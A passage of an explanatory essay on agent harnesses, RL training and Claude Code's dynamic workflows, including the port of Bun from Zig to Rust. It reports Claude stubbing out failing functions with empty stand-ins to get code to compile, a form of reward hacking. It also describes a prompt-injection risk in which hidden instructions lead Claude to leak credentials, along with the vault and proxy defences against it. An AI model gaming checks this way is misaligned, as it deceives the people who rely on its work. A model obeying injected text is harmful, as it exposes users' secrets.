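| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 57.8% in generic, 58.6% in own | see left | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

The two Claude models at the top of the index either gained or lost almost nothing, which supports micjm's title. The middle of the table fits it less well, because GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost only 0.8 (from 58.6% to 57.8%), though their index scores are nearly the same. How closely a developer has fitted a model to its own harness may matter as much as the model's ability.

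*How good is your harness?* is less dismissive of harnesses. It uses a statistical method to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best harness improves results about as much as choosing the best model. Some harnesses also work better with particular models. The result depends on which harnesses and models are compared, since including a few poor harnesses would make the choice of harness look more important.

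Naresh Jain's experiment in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. Jain had agents build the same web service ten times with a harness and ten times without, and graded each attempt with 178 tests the agents never saw. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) summarises the results. GPT-6 Sol passed every time in both conditions, but the harness raised the cost per attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68. A cheaper model passed three times out of ten without the harness and ten out of ten with it, at a lower cost per success than GPT-6 Sol alone. The harness included detailed specifications with worked examples, so part of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions. Even so, the pattern matches Anthropic's finding that its evaluator was worth paying for only when the task was beyond what the model could do reliably.

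### Adding only reinforcement learning

To find out what agentic training contributes, researchers need to add RL while keeping the base model and scaffolding fixed. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, and used no examples from a stronger model. They first trained it on its own successful attempts, after which it solved about 20% of SWE-bench Verified. They then applied RL to software tasks that took many steps, with rewards based on tests, and the score rose to 39%.

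The 19-point gain is much better evidence for Douglas's view than any comparison between Claude models, because it shows that multi-step RL can produce a large improvement by itself. But it does not show how much of Claude's improvement came from multi-step RL. The Qwen model started from a low score, was trained on the same kind of work as the test, and was tested on repairs that would mostly take a person less than an hour. It was also trained with the tools it used in the test, so part of the gain may have come from learning to use that particular scaffolding.

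### New abilities or better odds?

Even when a controlled comparison shows a gain from RL, it doesn't show what RL changed in the model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, gave base models and their RL-trained versions the same problems, many of them in mathematics and coding. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up with many attempts and often solved more problems. The researchers concluded that RL had made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

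Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If RL raises the success rate to 60%, a test that allows 100 attempts will hardly show the difference. But a user who gets one attempt will have a 60% chance of success instead of 5%.

Long tasks often allow only one attempt. Repeating several hours of work 100 times is expensive, and some actions, such as sending a message or deleting data, can't be undone. Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Where good tests exist, scaffolding can do some of this by making several attempts and choosing one, as the heavier set-up for Claude 3.7 did. RL makes the first attempt more likely to succeed, so the user has less need to pay for others. For long tasks, that is a large practical gain even if Yue and colleagues are right.

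Douglas disputed that RL was limited in this way. When Patel raised the finding, he replied that the study used Llama and Qwen models and had probably used far less compute for RL than had gone into training the base models. He considered compute a reasonable proxy for how much new ability training adds, and pointed out that DeepMind's game-playing systems had learned through RL to play better than people. His reply is plausible, but a small experiment cannot test it, and the companies that run large ones publish few details.

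Later studies give it some support. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues used RL to train a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider variety of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model several simple operations on strings of text, then used RL to train it to combine two at a time. The model could then solve problems that combined more than two, an ability that ordinary training on the same data did not produce. Much of a long task consists of chaining known steps into longer sequences, although string puzzles with exact answers are far simpler than building a program.

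## Who decides the steps: Claude Code and workflows written by Claude

As its models got better at long chains of steps, Anthropic let them decide more of the steps. Claude Code shows the extent and limits of this change.

### A small program around a loop

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and built the first version of Claude Code while learning to use the company's programming interface. He put it in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so he wouldn't have to design a user interface. When he asked Claude what music he was listening to, it wrote a short script in a programming language he didn't know to query his music player. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny describes a "product overhang", meaning that models could already do things that no product let them do.

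Claude Code is still a simple agent loop with tools for files and terminal commands, and its code fixes very little of the sequence of steps. It loads lasting instructions from a plain text file called CLAUDE.md. To compact long conversations, the team tried cutting old messages and rewriting old tool calls, then settled on asking Claude for a summary. Cherny said in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a 2025 interview, "When the model is so good, the simple thing usually works."

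In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar said the team had also dropped its special search tools because Claude could search with ordinary terminal commands. They kept the file-editing tool mainly so that the program could show users each change and ask them to approve it.

### Building for the next model

On a Y Combinator podcast in February 2026, Cherny explained why he keeps Claude Code thin. According to notes on the podcast in *All insights*, he estimated that scaffolding might extend what a model can do in some area by 10% to 20%, but the next model might make that work unnecessary. The estimate is a rule of thumb, and he offered no measurements for it. He advises founders to build for the model they expect in six months, according to Versolexis. His team rewrites its product so often that, by his account in Product Tapas,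 none of the code was six months old.

Cherny connects this approach to "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem. Sutton was writing about AI research, and AI Engineer's *Claude Code & the evolution of agentic coding* points out that Cherny extended the lesson to product design himself.

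The extension is reasonable, but waiting is risky. In Anthropic's *Building for the model that doesn't exist yet*, Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of Ramp, says his company has repeatedly removed scaffolding that newer models no longer needed. He adds that the product also has to work today, or Ramp won't have a business. Anthropic can wait more easily than most companies because the Claude Code team regularly talks with the researchers about what the next models should be able to do.

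Cherny's best-known claim about those models also applies only to fairly new and simple programs. He told Platformer that "coding is solved for the kinds of coding that I do", but said Claude still makes mistakes in the large, complicated systems of some customers.

### The 80% cut to the system prompt

Claude Code's system prompt is the standing instructions it gives the model. Wu and Shihipar confirmed to Willison that the team had cut it by 80% for the newest models, such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Older models still get the full prompt.

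Many of the deleted passages were examples, which had helped earlier models but made the newer ones less inventive. Others were prohibitions, which could confuse Claude when they conflicted with a user's request. The team also softened an instruction to verify every change to a user interface, a step that made little sense when the user wanted a quick wording fix. The new instruction explains why running the program is useful after larger changes and leaves Claude to judge when to do it.

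Wu said the team runs many tests on prompt changes but does not have "complete confidence" that each one helps. Willison noted that OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6, based on internal tests in which leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%.

### How a dynamic workflow runs

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic released dynamic workflows, which add a good deal of scaffolding to Claude Code. This time Claude writes the scaffolding itself. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* and the technical documentation from Anthropic describe a run as follows:

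1. The user asks for a workflow, or turns on a setting called "ultracode" that lets Claude decide when to use one.
2. Claude writes a short program for the task in JavaScript. It specifies which subagents to start, in what order, and what to do with their results. Each subagent is a separate Claude with its own context window.
3. Depending on the user's settings, Claude Code shows the planned phases and asks for approval. The user can read the script first.
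4. A separate program, the runtime, executes the script in the background. It can run tens or hundreds of subagents in parallel, for example one for each file.
5. Other subagents check the results, often with instructions to prove them wrong. The script can repeat the work until the tests pass or no new problems turn up.
6. The user's original session receives the final answer. The intermediate results stay in the script, so they don't fill that session's context window.

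In Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria explain the purpose of workflows written by Claude. In a long session, Claude may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own work when asked to judge it, and it can lose track of the original goal, especially after compaction. Giving each subagent a small job and a fresh context window reduces these problems. So in 2026 Anthropic was still building scaffolding to make up for weaknesses that training had not removed.

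### Workflow or agent?

While the script runs, it fits Schluntz and Zhang's 2024 definition of a workflow, because code fixes the order of the steps. The runtime blocks the script from using the clock or random numbers, so that a restarted run makes the same calls again. In 2024 a developer usually wrote that code and had to allow for every case in advance, whereas Claude now writes it for a single task after reading the request. An agent therefore does the planning, and agents also do the work inside each step, where every subagent runs its own loop.

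All five of the 2024 patterns reappear, mostly under new names:

| Pattern in 2024 | Form in dynamic workflows |
|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Phases that run in order, such as understanding the code, changing it and verifying the change |
| Routing | "Classify-and-act", in which one agent identifies the type of task and the script sends it to the right place |
| Parallelization | "Fan-out-and-synthesize" for separate parts of a job, and "tournament" for rival attempts at the same job |
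| Orchestrator-workers | Claude divides the task and writes the script that delegates the parts |
| Evaluator-optimizer | "Adversarial verification", repeated in a loop until the work passes |

The orchestrator has changed most. In 2024 it chose the subtasks within a sequence that a developer had written, and now it also writes the sequence.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Anthropic's main example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Anthropic bought the project in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many memory-management mistakes before the program can run.

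Accounts of the project's size differ because they count different things. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives 535,496 lines for the original Zig, excluding comments, and 1,009,272 lines added by the finished change. Anthropic's launch announcement gave roughly 750,000 lines of Rust and said that 99.8% of the existing tests passed. Sumner, however, reports that 100% passed on all six platforms when he merged the code on 14 May, 11 days after starting. The suite had about 60,000 tests on Linux. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked they were really running.

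Before the translation began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Over the 11 days he used about 50 workflows, with up to 64 Claudes at once. Typically, one Claude wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

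The process went wrong several times. Two minutes into the full run, Claudes working in the same folder began using version-control commands that interfered with each other's work, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins, which resembles reward hacking. Sumner fixed this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

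He spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and having Claude change them when he saw a problem. He also chose the main stages: translate everything, make it compile, get the basic commands working, then pass the tests. Claude wrote the code that organised each stage. The port is good evidence that Claude can run a very large job under an expert's supervision, but not that it could have planned the job alone.

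The new program passed every test but still behaved differently from the old one in some places. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside a certain kind of check in every build, while the Rust equivalent drops it from the released version. One of those checks contained code the program needed, so dropping it sometimes broke a feature for updating web pages during development. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding 563 Rust file names in his installed copy.

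The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though he says the team would never have spent that long on it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* argues that anyone repeating the project would need a motivated engineer who knows the code well, an extremely robust test suite and a large token budget. Sumner used an early version of Fable 5, and nobody has published a run of the same job with an older model or a single agent, so we can't tell how much the workflows contributed and how much the model did.

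### When not to use one

Anthropic warns that dynamic workflows can use far more tokens than an ordinary session. Shihipar and Bidasaria suggest that developers ask "does it really need more compute?" before using one for regular coding. They say most traditional coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers. The documentation recommends trying a workflow on one folder before running it on a whole project, and using a smaller model for the easier stages.

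Cherny calls dynamic workflows "a new form of test time compute", meaning computing power used for the user's task instead of for training. He uses them when he doesn't know the steps in advance, as when he asked Claude to speed up his team's automated tests and it found one improvement after another. For repetitive work he prefers a simple loop, which is close to Anthropic's 2024 advice against needless complexity.

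### What Claude doesn't get to decide

Some scaffolding has a different purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes a hosted service for running long tasks. It notes that harnesses contain assumptions about what Claude can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date, as the context resets for Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic therefore made the harness easy to replace and put more lasting parts outside it.

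In an early version, the harness, the record of the session and the workspace where Claude ran code shared one container, a sealed-off computing environment. If the container failed, the session was lost. The container also held credentials for other services, so an attacker could hide instructions in something Claude read (a prompt injection) and get Claude to reveal the credentials.

Anthropic separated the three parts. A log outside the harness now records each event in the session, and its entries can't be changed once added. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue. Claude can't access the credentials. When it needs an outside service, it sends the request to a proxy, which fetches the key from a secure vault and makes the call. Anthropic considered limiting what each key could do, but noted that this too relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with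 a limited key.

This suggests testing each piece of scaffolding by asking whether a more capable model would make it unnecessary. Context resets and prompt examples compensate for weaknesses, so developers should expect to remove them. The vault and the log set boundaries, which matter more as models improve because a more capable agent can do more damage with a stolen key. Some parts, such as a reviewer, do both. Claude may stop needing one to make up for its bias towards its own work, but a company may still want an independent check before it releases important code.

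Permissions also limit what Claude can do in a dynamic workflow. Its subagents go through permission checks, and a developer can block particular actions. In 2025 Cherny told Latent Space that a person should be there to stop dangerous commands, such as one that deletes everything on a disk. By July 2026, according to Wu, almost everyone at Anthropic used "auto mode", in which a second model judges whether each action should go ahead. The agent doing the work still can't approve its own risky actions, but the approval often comes from another Claude instead of a person. Wu said that for the main risks auto mode was much safer than the average human reviewer, but that it "doesn't catch 100% of things".

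At Anthropic, a named employee must approve any change to Claude Code's system prompt or other critical parts, while Claude alone reviews some of the less sensitive code.

To limit costs, the runtime caps the number of agents in each run, and users can set a token budget. A warning also appears when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or looks likely to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but it does not stop the workflow.

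### Why developers still write their own

The 2024 case for workflows written by developers still holds for routine jobs. A company that handles thousands of similar refund requests can test one script on past cases and use it unchanged for months. If Claude wrote a new script for each request, the company would pay for the planning every time and run each script untested. The budget of $0.10 per task in Zhang's example would hardly cover the planning, let alone a team of reviewers.

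A fixed script also makes auditing easier. Claude Code saves the script from every run, so an auditor can see exactly what Claude arranged, but a hundred tasks may leave a hundred different scripts to read. Asking users to approve each script helps only if they understand it.

Anthropic lets users save a script that worked well and run it again as a command. A team can store it with the rest of its code, review changes and use the same steps each time. In practice, this turns a dynamic workflow back into the kind Anthropic recommended in 2024, except that Claude wrote the first draft. The saved script will also contain workarounds for the model that was current when Claude wrote it, so the team will have to check periodically which ones it still needs.
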